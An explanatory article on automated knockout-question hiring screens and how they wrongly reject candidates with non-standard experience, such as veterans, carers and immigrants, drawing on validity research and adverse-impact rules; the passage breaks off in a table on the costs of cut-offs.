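# Automated hiring screens built from yes/no questions, and how they treat candidates with non-standard experience

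## How a yes/no hiring screen works

A yes/no screen is a set of yes/no questions whose answers decide by rule whether a job application goes forward. Employers usually run the screen in an applicant tracking system, the software they use to receive, filter and track applications. The strictest questions are knockout questions, where one wrong answer rejects the application regardless of what else it contains. One vacancy can bring in hundreds of applications, and *Setting Up Prescreening Question Functionality*, an SAP training course for users of its recruiting software, recommends knockout questions as a way to avoid reviewing every one.

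Most of these questions ask about something easy to check, such as a degree, as a proxy for the ability to do the job. Few test that ability directly. Proxies work well for people who followed the usual route, but they can miss non-standard experience, meaning ability gained in ways the questions do not describe, such as military service, foreign qualifications, self-teaching, caring work or a change of career.

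A yes/no screen may reject capable people whatever group they belong to. It may also reject members of a legally protected group more often than other applicants, and either harm can happen without the other.

### A warehouse post and its three applicants

Suppose a company in the United States needs a warehouse supervisor and screens applicants with ordinary questions. Rise's *Set up Applicant Auto-Rejection*, a help page for a Canadian personnel system, lists experience, education, licences or certificates, and work authorisation among the possible grounds for automatic rejection. SAP's course has trainees build a knockout question about weekend work. The question about career gaps reflects a filter described in *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 Harvard Business School and Accenture study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, which found it at nearly half of the employers who screened mid-skilled applicants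 by software.

The form has six questions, and a "No" to any of them rejects the application. Three people apply, and each of them could do the job well.

| Question | Army supply sergeant | Returning carer | Immigrant with a foreign degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a bachelor's degree from an accredited institution? | **No** | Yes | **No** |
| Have you supervised staff in logistics for at least five years? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
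| Is your work history free of gaps longer than six months? | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Do you hold the named warehouse-software certificate? | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Do you have the right to work in the United States? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can you work night shifts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sergeant ran an army depot for nine years and learned stock control on the army's own system. That left no time for a degree and no reason to take a civilian software certificate. Fuller and colleagues describe an almost identical case, in which a veteran has the skills for a hard-to-fill post but lacks the specific civilian credential on their CV.

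A candidate who supervised a distribution centre for eight years, then spent three years looking after a parent, is rejected at the third question, which screens for employment gaps. Fuller and colleagues point out that such a filter has no information about the cause of a gap. It therefore treats a dependant's illness, a difficult pregnancy and a military spouse's relocation the same way.

The immigrant has an engineering degree from a university abroad and has managed a port warehouse. The first question requires a degree from "an accredited institution" but doesn't name the accrediting body. Auburn University in Alabama uses the same phrase in a sample knockout question. The immigrant's university is recognized in its own country but not in the United States, so the applicant, wanting to be honest, picks "No".

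### From the form to the rejection email

The employer writes the rule before anyone applies. Gem's *Knockout questions* lists the parts of a rule: a question, an operator, a value that triggers the rule, an action, a rejection reason that only the hiring team can see, and an optional email with a set sending time. The question can also ask for a number, which a cut-off turns into a yes or no. In an example from Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions*, the rule "years of experience, lesser than, 5" rejects a candidate who enters 3, and no one reviews the case.

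When the sergeant submits the form, the software stores the six answers and compares them with the rules in order. Gem and Kula both stop at the first rule that matches. If the company has set one rule per question in the order of the form, the record will show that the sergeant failed the degree question but won't show a rejection for the certificate. If a manager read that record and dropped the degree requirement, the certificate rule would still reject the next sergeant. Workable, another tracking system, partly avoids this problem by listing up to three of the questions that led to a rejection.

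The application then changes status. Workable moves it to a "Disqualified" tab and logs the event without a user's name, because no user took the action. In Ashby, according to *Auto-Reject Applications*, the feed attributes the move to "Ashby Bot". The sergeant may receive the same confirmation email as everyone else. Homerun sends the rejection at noon on the next working day, according to Valesca's *Automatically disqualifying candidates with knockout questions*. JazzHR's *Product Update* describes an optional delay "to soften the blow", while Rise sends no automatic notice. A delay may be kind, but it also means the applicant cannot tell whether the decision took a second or a day. CharityJob's *How to use Screening Questions* confirms that its candidates cannot see which answers disqualify them.

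Employers can choose whether an answer leads to rejection or to something milder. Oracle's *Prescreening Candidates* describes three results an employer can attach to each answer. The candidate can pass, be rejected, or have their file marked "to be verified" by a person. The employer can also require the candidate to explain an answer. On the job site Indeed, an employer can mark most ready-made questions as required or preferred. Candidates who don't meet a required criterion go to a "Rejected" list, while those who don't meet a preferred one only get a note on their file.

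Even when a screen rejects candidates automatically, a person may still check one of the two answers. The State of Tennessee's *Why did I get an email saying I met the qualifications* tells job seekers that a "No" to the minimum-qualifications question ends the application automatically, while a recruiter later checks every "Yes". A candidate who is unsure and answers "No" therefore misses that check. If the immigrant had answered "Yes", a recruiter would have looked at the degree and perhaps accepted it.

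The software also applies rules that employers have set up wrongly. An example in Oracle's *Guidelines for Scoring Questions* gives the disqualifying score to people who answer "Yes" to being entitled to work in the United States, which is surely a mistake. An employer who copied it would reject every eligible applicant. According to SAP's *Job Applications are Getting Disqualifying Unexpectedly (Pre-Screening Questions)*, people who had answered everything correctly were rejected because someone added a knockout question after they applied. Some products prevent the worst mistakes. Kula, for instance, doesn't let employers save a rule that would reject everyone.

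### Knockout questions and ranking scores

With a ranking score, each answer earns points, the software adds them up, and recruiters start reading from the top of the list. A weak answer moves an applicant down the list but doesn't remove them. The carer, with five good answers out of six, would rank high if the answers were weighted equally, but would still fail a knockout question about gaps.

A scored question can act as a knockout question once the employer sets a minimum total. In SAP's exercise, two questions carry 25 points each, a third carries 50, and the required score is 75. An applicant who gets the 50-point question and one 25-point question right passes. An applicant who gets only the two 25-point questions right scores 50 and is automatically rejected, so the 50-point question is in effect a knockout question, even though nobody marked it as one. For questions that are marked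 as disqualifying, SAP's *How Pre-Screening Questions Feature Works in Recruiting Module* states that an applicant who answers wrong is rejected regardless of score and weight.

### Who or what supplies the answer

Software can take answers from an applicant's CV as well as from the form they click through. It can do this by matching words, as in Greenhouse's *Talent Filtering keyword search* (2025), which lets recruiters search for CVs that contain all of a set of required terms, or any of a set of preferred ones. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can also check the CV against a written criterion. In Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, the model marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided and gives its reasoning. Recruiters can then sort applicants by the percentage of criteria they met.

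The answer to a screening question can depend on whether it comes from the candidate or the CV. Asked about five years of supervising in logistics, the sergeant clicks "Yes", but a search of the CV for "logistics" finds nothing because it uses the words "supply" and "materiel". A language model might make the connection, though how accurately such models read CVs is a separate question. Spark Hire's CV reader shows the same grey mark when a candidate does not meet a requirement and when the CV does not mention it, so a carer who forgot to list the software certificate gets the same mark as one who never earned it.

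Sources disagree on whether software rejects candidates based on the CV alone. Fuller and colleagues write that systems automatically screen out CVs with a long gap. Huntr, a job-search company, reviewed the major tracking systems and interviewed recruiters, and concluded that none rejects a CV without a human and that knockout questions are the main automated filter. Neither source settles the question, because Fuller's evidence is what executives reported in early 2020 and Huntr sells CV-writing software. The product manuals tend to support Huntr's conclusion. Greenhouse states that its matching tool sorts candidates into categories and never rejects them. But recruiters using Ashby can filter candidates by the model's assessments and then act on the whole list at once, so the person making the decision may read very little.

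### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 people apply for the warehouse post and 40 could do the job. The screen passes 30 applicants, of whom 24 could do the job and 6 could not. It rejects the other 16 capable applicants, including our three. Those 16 are wrongful rejections, which statisticians call false negatives, and the 6 are wrongful passes, or false positives.

Unequal treatment of groups is measured by comparing their selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a step. If 21 of 60 male applicants and 9 of 40 female applicants pass, the rates are 35% for men and 22.5% for women. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 22.5 divided by 35, or 0.64. *Select Issues* (2023), a guide from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, includes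 an example in which 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advance. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5.

Both ratios fall short of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The EEOC (1978) adopted the rule as part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The second exception applies to the warehouse figures. With 100 applicants, a standard significance test puts the probability of a gap that wide between men and women arising by chance at roughly 18%, but with 1,000 applicants and the same rates, it would almost never arise by chance.

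In law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The gap question alone could do this, even though it doesn't mention sex. If it stops 12 of the 40 women and 6 of the 60 men, then 70% of women and 90% of men get past it, so the women's pass rate is 0.78 times the men's.

None of these ratios measures wrongful rejection. If the same screen passed 18 men and 12 women, both groups would have a pass rate of 30% and the impact ratio would be 1.0, but the screen might still have rejected 16 capable people. A perfect screen that passed exactly the 40 capable applicants, 28 men and 12 women, would wrongly reject no one, yet its impact ratio would again be 0.64.

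Non-standard experience is not a protected category. The EEOC enforces federal laws against discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, age (40 and over) and genetic information. A self-taught applicant screened out by a degree question therefore has no discrimination claim on that ground alone. But non-standard experience can overlap with the protected categories. Applicants with foreign degrees often have a foreign national origin, and a career gap may come from pregnancy, which the EEOC counts under sex, or from an illness that amounts to a disability. The EEOC's list also omits military service, but other US statutes protect veterans, and Greenhouse has an outside auditor test its matching tool for bias by veteran status.

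### Why wrongful rejections stay out of sight

An employer can discover a wrongful pass when a new supervisor cannot run the shift. It usually can't discover a wrongful rejection, because it never sees how the rejected person would have worked. Suppose a screen passes 30 of 100 applicants, and the company hires five of them, four of whom do well. The company would see the same good result whether the screen had rejected 16 capable people or none, because it doesn't learn how any of the 70 rejected applicants would have performed.

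Ordinary settings make the blind spot worse. CharityJob doesn't email employers about a new application if a question has disqualified the candidate, and Fuller and colleagues observe that the recruiter will never see an application that fails the gap filter, even if it meets every other requirement. Most systems do keep the files, and a recruiter can usually move a candidate back. CareerPlug's *Sending rejection emails automatically to disqualified applicants* advises employers to monitor the people their questions disqualify, and to adjust the questions, before they switch on automatic rejection emails. This is sensible and would probably have saved the carer's application, but a recruiter who reads the rejected files can only find people who look capable, and cannot find out how they would have performed.

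In Fuller and colleagues' survey, 88% of employers agreed that their process screens out qualified high-skilled candidates because they do not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for mid-skilled candidates. These figures reflect opinions about candidates whose work the respondents had never seen, and they don't show how many such candidates there were.

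## Choosing which requirements may be absolute

An employer seldom learns which candidates its screen wrongly rejected, so it has to justify each knockout question before applications arrive. Personnel psychologists do this with a job analysis, which starts with the work and covers degrees, years of experience and certificates last, if at all.

### From tasks to requirements

IPMA-HR, a US association of public-sector personnel managers, explains in a series of articles how to set minimum qualifications, the education and experience an applicant must have to be considered. An analyst lists the tasks of the job with people who know it well, usually supervisors and experienced workers. Together they identify the knowledge, skills and abilities each task requires, and mark the ones a new worker needs on arrival. They leave out skills that people learn in the first months, because IPMA-HR reads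 the Uniform Guidelines as letting employers test only for what the job demands at the time of hire. The analyst then works out what schooling, training or work would supply the remaining skills, and this becomes the minimum qualification.

In IPMA-HR's example, the job analysis finds that workers must write clear reports, read job materials and do arithmetic, all at high-school level. The employer condenses these findings into one requirement, a high school diploma or a GED (the US certificate for people who pass an equivalent set of tests). Even a careful analysis can thus lead to a requirement that checks a proxy instead of the skills themselves. This requirement is stricter than the findings because people can also learn to write reports outside school. Someone who left school at sixteen and has written reports for ten years has the skill but fails the question.

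The analyst guards against this by asking the experts two questions. The first is whether someone whose work was barely acceptable on the first day would need the requirement. If not, it is a preference. The analyst specifies a barely acceptable worker because people who know a job well tend to describe a good colleague when asked what it takes. The second question is whether people can gain the same skill another way. If so, the requirement can stay only if that route is listed as an alternative.

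For the warehouse post, the result might look like this:

| Task | What it takes | Needed on the first day? | Where people learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct a night crew and correct its mistakes | Supervising people | Yes | Any job in charge of a crew, civilian or military |
| Keep stock records accurate | Stock control | Yes | Any depot, port, shop or hospital store |
| Enter stock in the company's program | Knowing that program | No | Training in the first weeks |
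| Write up accidents and shortages | Clear written English | Yes | School, work or self-teaching |
| Be on site through the night | Availability | Yes | No other route |

Nothing in the table requires a bachelor's degree or an unbroken work history. A degree would meet the written English requirement, but so would many other things.

Many employers skip the middle of the procedure. IPMA-HR observes that public agencies often carry out a proper job analysis for their tests but set minimum qualifications by simply asking experts how much education and experience the job needs. Nobody can trace the experts' number back to a task. According to Fuller and colleagues, most private companies add new skills and preferences to an old job description and never start afresh, so old requirements pile up. Some of these requirements have been hard to defend. IPMA-HR recalls that the US Department of Justice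 challenged police forces' height requirements, which kept out women and Asian applicants and which the forces could not show to be valid. Others have challenged local governments for requiring driving licences for jobs that involve no driving and for blanket diploma requirements, the kind of rule at issue in the 1971 Supreme Court case Griggs v. Duke Power.

A federal court has reviewed one version of the procedure, which Buster, Roth and Bobko published in 2005 as *A Process for Content Validation of Education and Experience-Based Minimum Qualifications* and IPMA-HR summarises in the second article of its series. They developed it for a senior management post in a state agency. It links tasks to skills and skills to qualifications, and adds a check that Levine, Maye, Ulm and Gordon had introduced in 1997. The court heard expert testimony about three jobs and found that the process met the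 Uniform Guidelines and produced "content-valid" minimum qualifications. For another job, Buster, Roth and Bobko showed that their qualifications might cause less adverse impact than an earlier set.

Content validity means that experts can logically connect a requirement to the work. It doesn't show that people who meet the requirement perform better than people who don't. IPMA-HR adds that courts have accepted content validity arguments when the employer also supplied further proof, which small employers may struggle to produce. It recommends a cheaper safeguard from a 2005 paper by Will Martin of New York State's civil service department, which is to write down in advance what counts as equivalent to what and to define the terms. A company with one vacancy won't hire an analyst, but a manager and two supervisors could fill in a table like the one above in an afternoon.

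### Reading a validity figure

To find out whether people who meet a requirement do better work, researchers correlate the requirement with later performance, usually as rated by supervisors, and pool many such studies in a meta-analysis. The resulting validity runs from 0, where the requirement predicts nothing, to 1, where it predicts performance perfectly.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reworked the figures the field had relied on since 1998. Raw correlations with job performance are too low because supervisors' ratings are unreliable, so researchers divide them by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which Sackett and colleagues generally put at 0.60. For tests of job-specific knowledge, an observed correlation of 0.31 becomes 0.31/√0.60, or 0.40.

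Sackett and colleagues kept that correction but disputed another, which accounts for employees varying less than applicants do. They vary less because the employer has already turned some applicants away, and this too can hide part of a correlation. Earlier researchers estimated the effect from studies of applicants and applied that estimate to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, whom employers had mostly chosen by some other method, and in those studies the effect is small. Without the excess correction, the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, fell less, from 0.51 to 0.42, and now rank first.

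These figures are easier to judge as numbers of people. In this example, a company uses a single measure to reject the lower-scoring half of the 100 warehouse applicants from before, 40 of whom could do the job. If the measure and the applicants' performance both follow a bell curve, the wrongful rejections are as follows. The validities are from Sackett and colleagues, except the one for certification tests, which is from *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* by Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues (2025).

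| Measure | Validity | Capable applicants rejected, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0 | 20.0 |
| Relevant experience before hire | 0.07 | 18.9 |
| Education level | 0.10 | 18.5 |
| Score on a professional certification test | 0.21 | 16.7 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 14.8 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 13.7 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 13.3 |

A degree question saves time for an employer with 500 applications and one recruiter, and it is better than chance by one or two people in 40. But drawing lots would save as much time, and it would not reject the same people at every company they applied to.

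However, the figures can't show how someone without a degree would have done in a job that has only ever gone to people with one, and the employer can't know this either. The figures are also averages over very different kinds of work, so a low average for education doesn't mean that hospitals should stop requiring surgeons to have a medical degree.

### Degrees

Employers use a degree as a sign of persistence, basic skills and general capability, according to *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Requiring a degree excludes the 62% of Americans who don't have one.

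The validity of 0.10 for education level is old and poorly documented. Schmidt and Hunter used it in their 1998 summary but took it from a 1984 paper, and Sackett and colleagues could not re-estimate it because that paper gave too little information. A later meta-analysis by Ng and Feldman, which drew on nearly 300 studies, found almost the same value. *Does education level matter?* (2009), a post on a personnel-testing blog, reports that education correlated at 0.09 with supervisors' ratings, 0.24 with objective measures of performance, 0.25 with creativity and −0.22 with absenteeism. The correlation with performance in training was −0.03, which weakens the case for preferring graduates because they learn fast.

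Ng and Feldman concluded that education has "quite robust validity" as a screening device, while the blogger concluded from the same numbers that it is a poor one. The disagreement depends partly on what an employer wants. A company with an absenteeism problem could cite the correlation of −0.22. But with a correlation of that size, a great many reliable people have no degree, and an absolute rule rejects all of them. In three of the six relationships that Ng and Feldman examined, the link between education and performance was also stronger for men than for women, or for white workers than for minorities. A degree question is therefore even less informative for some legally protected groups.

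Education level is a crude measure, and Ng and Feldman did not separate relevant degrees from irrelevant ones. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Making the grade?*, found a correlation of 0.21 between academic performance and job performance, rising to between 0.30 and 0.50 when the courses closely matched the later job. These correlations only compare people who studied, so they can't show how graduates compare with people who never went to university. They do suggest that what people learned matters more than whether they studied, and a question that accepts any bachelor's degree doesn't check what they learned.

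Sigelman and colleagues also found that about 76% of job adverts for logisticians require a bachelor's degree, but only 46% of working logisticians have one. Logisticians do work close to our supervisor's, and more than half of them would fail the warehouse company's first question.

### Years of experience

Years of experience are a proxy for skill learned on the job. The evidence for using them once looked stronger. Their validity was 0.18 in the 1998 summary, but most of the underlying studies compared workers by how long they had been in their current job. Someone who has worked in a warehouse for five years knows its people, layout and customers, which an applicant with five years' experience elsewhere does not.

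Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, therefore looked only at experience that workers had gained before they joined. Across 44 samples and 11,785 people, this experience correlated at 0.06 with job performance. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation to just 0.07, the value Sackett and colleagues adopted. The correlation was 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with staying or leaving. Data from the three studies that had the necessary information suggest that correcting for the narrower range of people whom employers hire would raise the correlation by only around 5%.

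The researchers offer two explanations for this surprising result in a post for LSE Business Review. A count of years doesn't show how well someone did the job, and work with the same title can differ greatly between organisations. They infer that employers who screen on experience are probably turning away applicants who would have performed well. Yet over 80% of the job adverts in an analysis they cite required or preferred experience, including many for entry-level jobs.

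Their meta-analysis found an exception for workers who had just started, whose experience predicted performance somewhat better, although only a few studies could test this. This gives some reason to require experience in jobs where a new worker must perform immediately without training, such as supervising a crew alone at night. It supports requiring that candidates have done the task before, but doesn't justify accepting those with five years of experience and rejecting those with four.

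The average may also hide differences between jobs, so an employer can't tell from it how well experience predicts performance in its own job. In a follow-up for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the standard deviation of true validities for experience at 0.11. Under their method, validity would range from about −0.07 to 0.21 across the middle 80% of settings. At the top of that range, experience predicts performance about as well as grades do, while at the bottom, more experience goes with slightly worse performance.

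Career changers and young applicants fail an experience question by definition. Others fail it because they had fewer chances to get the experience, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues mention women, racial minorities and disabled people as possible examples. In Sackett and colleagues' 2023 table, white people have more years of job experience than Black people, by 0.49 standard deviations. If experience followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off that half of the white applicants passed would let through about 31% of the Black applicants. The impact ratio would be 0.62, and the question has a validity of 0.07. The difference may not come from applicants for the same post, so a given employer's ratio could be quite different.

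### Employment gaps

A gap in a work history is a proxy for outdated skills, unreliability, a lack of commitment, or possible rejection by other employers. None of the tables by Sackett and colleagues includes gaps, and the figures on experience are only indirectly relevant. If the amount of experience before hire predicts so little, six missing months should not matter much.

The most reasonable of these worries is that an applicant's skills are out of date. Fuller and colleagues accept that people out of work risk falling behind on the skills employers want, especially when companies bring in new technology. A warehouse employer that replaced its stock system last year has some reason to wonder about someone who left work three years ago to become a carer. But the employer can ask about stock systems directly, and so also identify applicants who have worked without a break but never used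 one. Each rejection over a gap also makes the gap longer, and some applicants respond by rewriting their CVs to hide it.

Most of the evidence on the use of this filter comes from *Hidden Workers*. Fuller and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, along with more than 8,000 people they call hidden workers, who work part-time but want more hours, have long been looking for a job, or have stopped looking but would work under the right conditions. The group includes carers, veterans, immigrants, disabled people, relocated spouses and former prisoners, and they estimate that the United States alone has more than 27 million hidden workers. More than 90% of the employers used recruiting software to do a first filtering or ranking of candidates, and 48% filtered mid-skilled candidates on employment gaps longer than six months.

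The 88% and 94% figures for employers who believe they screen out qualified people come from the same survey. They are based on employers' opinions rather than counts of rejected candidates, and they date from 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted hiring. Accenture, a consulting firm, contributed staff and expertise for free, and Fuller discloses a paid role in one of its programmes.

Companies that deliberately hired hidden workers told the researchers that these employees did better than their colleagues on six measures, including productivity, quality of work and attendance. This is the study's closest evidence on performance, and it deserves some caution because managers who chose such a policy have a reason to think well of it. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that an employment gap indicates a bad worker.

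At present, hiring software mostly screens applicants out for reasons such as a missing degree or a gap in employment. Fuller and colleagues want employers to use it instead to find applicants who have the few skills and experiences the job really depends on. On our form, the carer's eight years in a distribution centre would then count first, and the three years away from work might never come up.

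### Licences and certificates

A licence, unlike a certificate, gives its holder legal permission to do something. A truck driver without a commercial driving licence can't lawfully drive the truck, however well they drive. As IPMA-HR points out, the law imposes many requirements of this kind, so the employer has no discretion about them. The employer can make the licence question absolute without any figure on validity, provided the job actually includes the licensed task.

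Employers decide for themselves whether to require a certificate, usually as evidence that someone knows a product or a method. The best available figure is the 0.21 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found in 2025 for the tests behind professional certification. That figure is for test scores, which a screen ignores if it checks only whether the applicant holds the certificate. The same analysis gives 0.36 for tests of job-specific knowledge and 0.47 for tests that employers used to select or promote people. A company that cares about stock control would learn more by asking applicants ten good questions about it than by checking whether they hold a certificate.

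Requiring any single certificate also sets a narrow target. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) cites a count of over 1.1 million distinct credentials on offer in the United States by 2024, from weekend courses to programmes lasting many months. The report, published by the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, an organisation that promotes hiring without degrees, strongly favours credentials and advises employers to map particular ones to particular jobs. It also reports that technology companies rarely list credentials in their adverts, yet are the most likely of the five sectors studied to hire people who hold them. Holding a certificate seems to help candidates there, but a knockout question about one can only exclude people who lack it, as it does the sergeant.

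### What happened when employers dropped the degree

Of the four criteria, the degree is the one that many employers have dropped, so it can show what removing a requirement achieves. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* reports that in a 2026 survey of 2,000 US employers by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup, 23% said they had dropped degree requirements for some roles in the past three years and another 20% said they were doing so.

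Hiring changed much less. Sigelman and colleagues studied 11,300 roles for which large firms had dropped the degree requirement in 2014 or later, counting each occupation at each employer as one role. They used a database of 65 million workers' career histories to compare hires before and after the change. The share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Since firms had dropped the requirement for only 3.6% of roles, the researchers estimated that the change affected about 97,000 of the 77 million US hires in 2023, or fewer than 1 in 700.

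The average combines three kinds of firm. At 37% of firms, hiring of people without degrees rose by about 18% and stayed up. Another 45%, including Bank of America, Amazon and Oracle, changed their job adverts but not their hiring. The remaining 18% made progress and then slid back.

Later work using different measures supports a similar conclusion. Rao and colleagues found that companies raised the share of hires with non-degree credentials by only 2 percentage points when they removed degree requirements.

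State governments have gone further, at least in formal policy. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) counts 25 states that had committed to removing unnecessary degree requirements, beginning with Maryland in 2022. Tennessee's law comes very close to the job analyst's question about other routes. It allows a state agency to require a bachelor's degree only if the necessary skills cannot reasonably be gained any other way. After adjusting for differences between states and occupations and for the general trend, Heck and colleagues estimate that each additional year under such a policy cut the share of state job adverts requiring a degree by 2.5 percentage points.

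They measured adverts rather than hiring, though, and three of the four work for Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for workers without degrees. The group's own case study, *How the State of Maryland Expanded Access to State Jobs for STARs*, reports 34% more applicants without degrees within six months of Maryland's change, but that figure doesn't measure hiring either. States could certainly remove more degree requirements. Brookings' *States are leading the effort to remove degree requirements from government jobs* notes that 69% of general and operations managers in state government hold a bachelor's degree, against 45% of those in private companies.

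The effect may be small because the degree was a good filter, and hiring managers who look at everyone still find graduates better. The retention evidence doesn't fit this explanation very well. At the firms where hiring really changed, workers without degrees were 10 percentage points more likely to stay than their colleagues with degrees. But retention doesn't measure performance, and people who moved into these roles without a degree got an average pay rise of 25%, which could also explain why they stayed.

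Sigelman and colleagues put more weight on what happens after the job is advertised. A manager who has to fill a post quickly compares candidates with one another, and a degree remains an easy way to choose between them. They also note that the firms where nothing changed had already been hiring somewhat more people without degrees, so there may have been less to gain.

With a yes/no screen, an employer can also drop the degree requirement from the advert but forget to delete the separate knockout rule. Even if it deletes both, applicants like the sergeant still face the certificate rule. The Hechinger Report's *No college degree, no problem?* also warns that layoffs could tempt employers to bring the degree filter back by sending more graduates into the job market. Even with a validity of 0.10, the filter will look attractive again whenever employers have too many applications.

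### Sorting the six warehouse questions

With the job analysis and the validity figures side by side, the company's six questions fall out like this:

| Question | Status | Why, and what could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to work in the United States | Absolute | The law demands it and nothing can stand in for it |
| Night shifts | Absolute | The crew works at night, and no skill makes up for absence |
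| Five years supervising in logistics | Replaceable | Having run a crew and kept stock, in any setting |
| Named warehouse-software certificate | Replaceable | Experience with any comparable system, or a short test of stock control |
| Bachelor's degree | Unnecessary | No task calls for one; a writing exercise would test the reports |
| No gap longer than six months | Unnecessary | No task calls for it; ask about current skills if they matter |

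The night-shift question is absolute only if the company would make no exceptions. If supervisors rotate and could swap shifts, the company should talk to a candidate who answers "No" before deciding. The experience question is the hardest to place because it has almost no validity, and one could argue for dropping it. It stays in the table because a supervisor who has never directed anyone would be alone with a crew on the first night, the situation in which experience seems to predict best. Neither the tasks nor the research supports requiring five years, so the company should be ready to give up that number.

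All three of our applicants would now get through, but so would more people who can't do the job. The company would have to identify them later with a test or a structured interview, which takes staff time that the old form saved. The extra time would be small for a post with 30 applicants but large for one with 3,000, where a short test of stock control would be a better way to cut the number than bringing back the degree question.

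This sorting of requirements applies only to this post. If the warehouse stored medicines and the law required a pharmacist on the night shift, the degree needed for a pharmacist's licence would become an absolute requirement, and the sergeant would rightly fail the screen.

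## Wording the question and setting the cut-off

A requirement kept after the job analysis still has to be written as a question with a fixed set of answers. A cut-off in the wrong place, or wording that fits only one kind of career, can screen out people who meet the requirement.

### What a cut-off throws away

The cut-off on the warehouse form is five years of supervising, so an applicant with 4.9 years gets the same result as one with none, and an applicant with 5.0 years gets the same result as one with twenty. Assume that applicants' experience has a standard deviation of five years and a validity of 0.07, the figure researchers found for relevant experience. Applicants with 4.9 and 5.0 years then get different results, although their expected performance differs by little more than a thousandth of a standard deviation. Applicants with five and twenty years get the same result, although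 the expected difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, gives a formula for the loss when a quantity follows a bell curve. If the graded quantity correlates with performance at r, its yes/no version correlates at e × r, where

e = h / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of applicants who pass, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. When half pass, h is 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so e is 0.80. When only the top fifth pass, h is 0.280 and the square root is 0.4, so e is 0.70. For a test of stock control with a validity of 0.40, the loss looks like this:

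| Share of applicants who pass | Factor e | Validity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 31% | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 16% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 7% | 0.52 | 0.21 |

A lenient cut-off loses as much information as the corresponding strict one, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. Rejecting only the bottom fifth gives the same factor, 0.70, as passing only the top fifth. Cohen concedes that real data never follow the normal curve exactly and may give factors 1% to 15% higher.

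Cohen was writing for researchers, who often split their data into "high" and "low" groups. In one of the paper's examples, splitting a sample of 80 people at the mean reduces its statistical power to that of 50 people with full measurements. Medical statisticians still argue against the habit, which *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* calls "dichotomania". A 2020 guide, *Individual participant data meta-analysis to examine interactions*, says researchers can rarely, if ever, justify treating someone just below a cut-off as completely different from someone just above it.

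An employer has more excuse than a researcher for reducing a number to yes or no, since it must eventually accept or reject every candidate. If it uses only one test, a cut-off on the score picks the same people as a ranking would. The lost detail matters when there is a later step. Once 4.9 years of experience has been recorded as "No", nobody can weigh it against an excellent record elsewhere, and a recruiter who sees only "Yes" can't tell five years from twenty.

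Some job requirements have a strict limit. If the law sets a minimum age for operating a machine, an applicant a month too young can't legally do the job, so the cut-off discards no relevant information. Fixed cut-offs also have practical advantages. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, argues that thresholds doctors set in advance are easier to use and reproduce when data are scarce. A hiring cut-off has the same advantages, because it is the same for every applicant and a tired recruiter can't change it.

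Employers can recover much of the loss by asking applicants to choose a band, which still takes only one click. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) points out that the loss is smaller with three or more groups than with two. If each band counts at its average value, the factor is 0.89 for three equal bands and 0.93 for four.

### Choosing a cut-off by what the errors cost

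The best place for a cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general rule for decisions with two outcomes. Applied to a screen, it passes an applicant whose chance of being able to do the job is at least

cost of a wrongful pass / (cost of a wrongful pass + cost of a wrongful rejection)

Suppose the warehouse company gives a stock-control test with a validity of 0.40 to its 100 applicants, 40 of whom could do the job. Everyone who passes gets an interview, which costs $60 in staff time. The company estimates that interviewing a capable applicant is worth $300 on average, after allowing for the chance that it hires someone else. A wrongful pass costs $60, and a wrongful rejection costs $240, which is the $300 less the cost of the interview. The threshold for an interview is therefore a 60/300, or 20%, chance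 that the applicant is capable.

If scores and performance both follow bell curves, only the bottom 10% of scorers have less than a 20% chance of being able to do the job. The table compares that cut-off with three others.

| Who fails the test | Capable applicants rejected | Others passed | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 60 | $3,600 |
| Bottom 10% | 1.5 | 51.7 | $3,500 |
| Bottom half | 13.7 | 23.7 | $4,700 |
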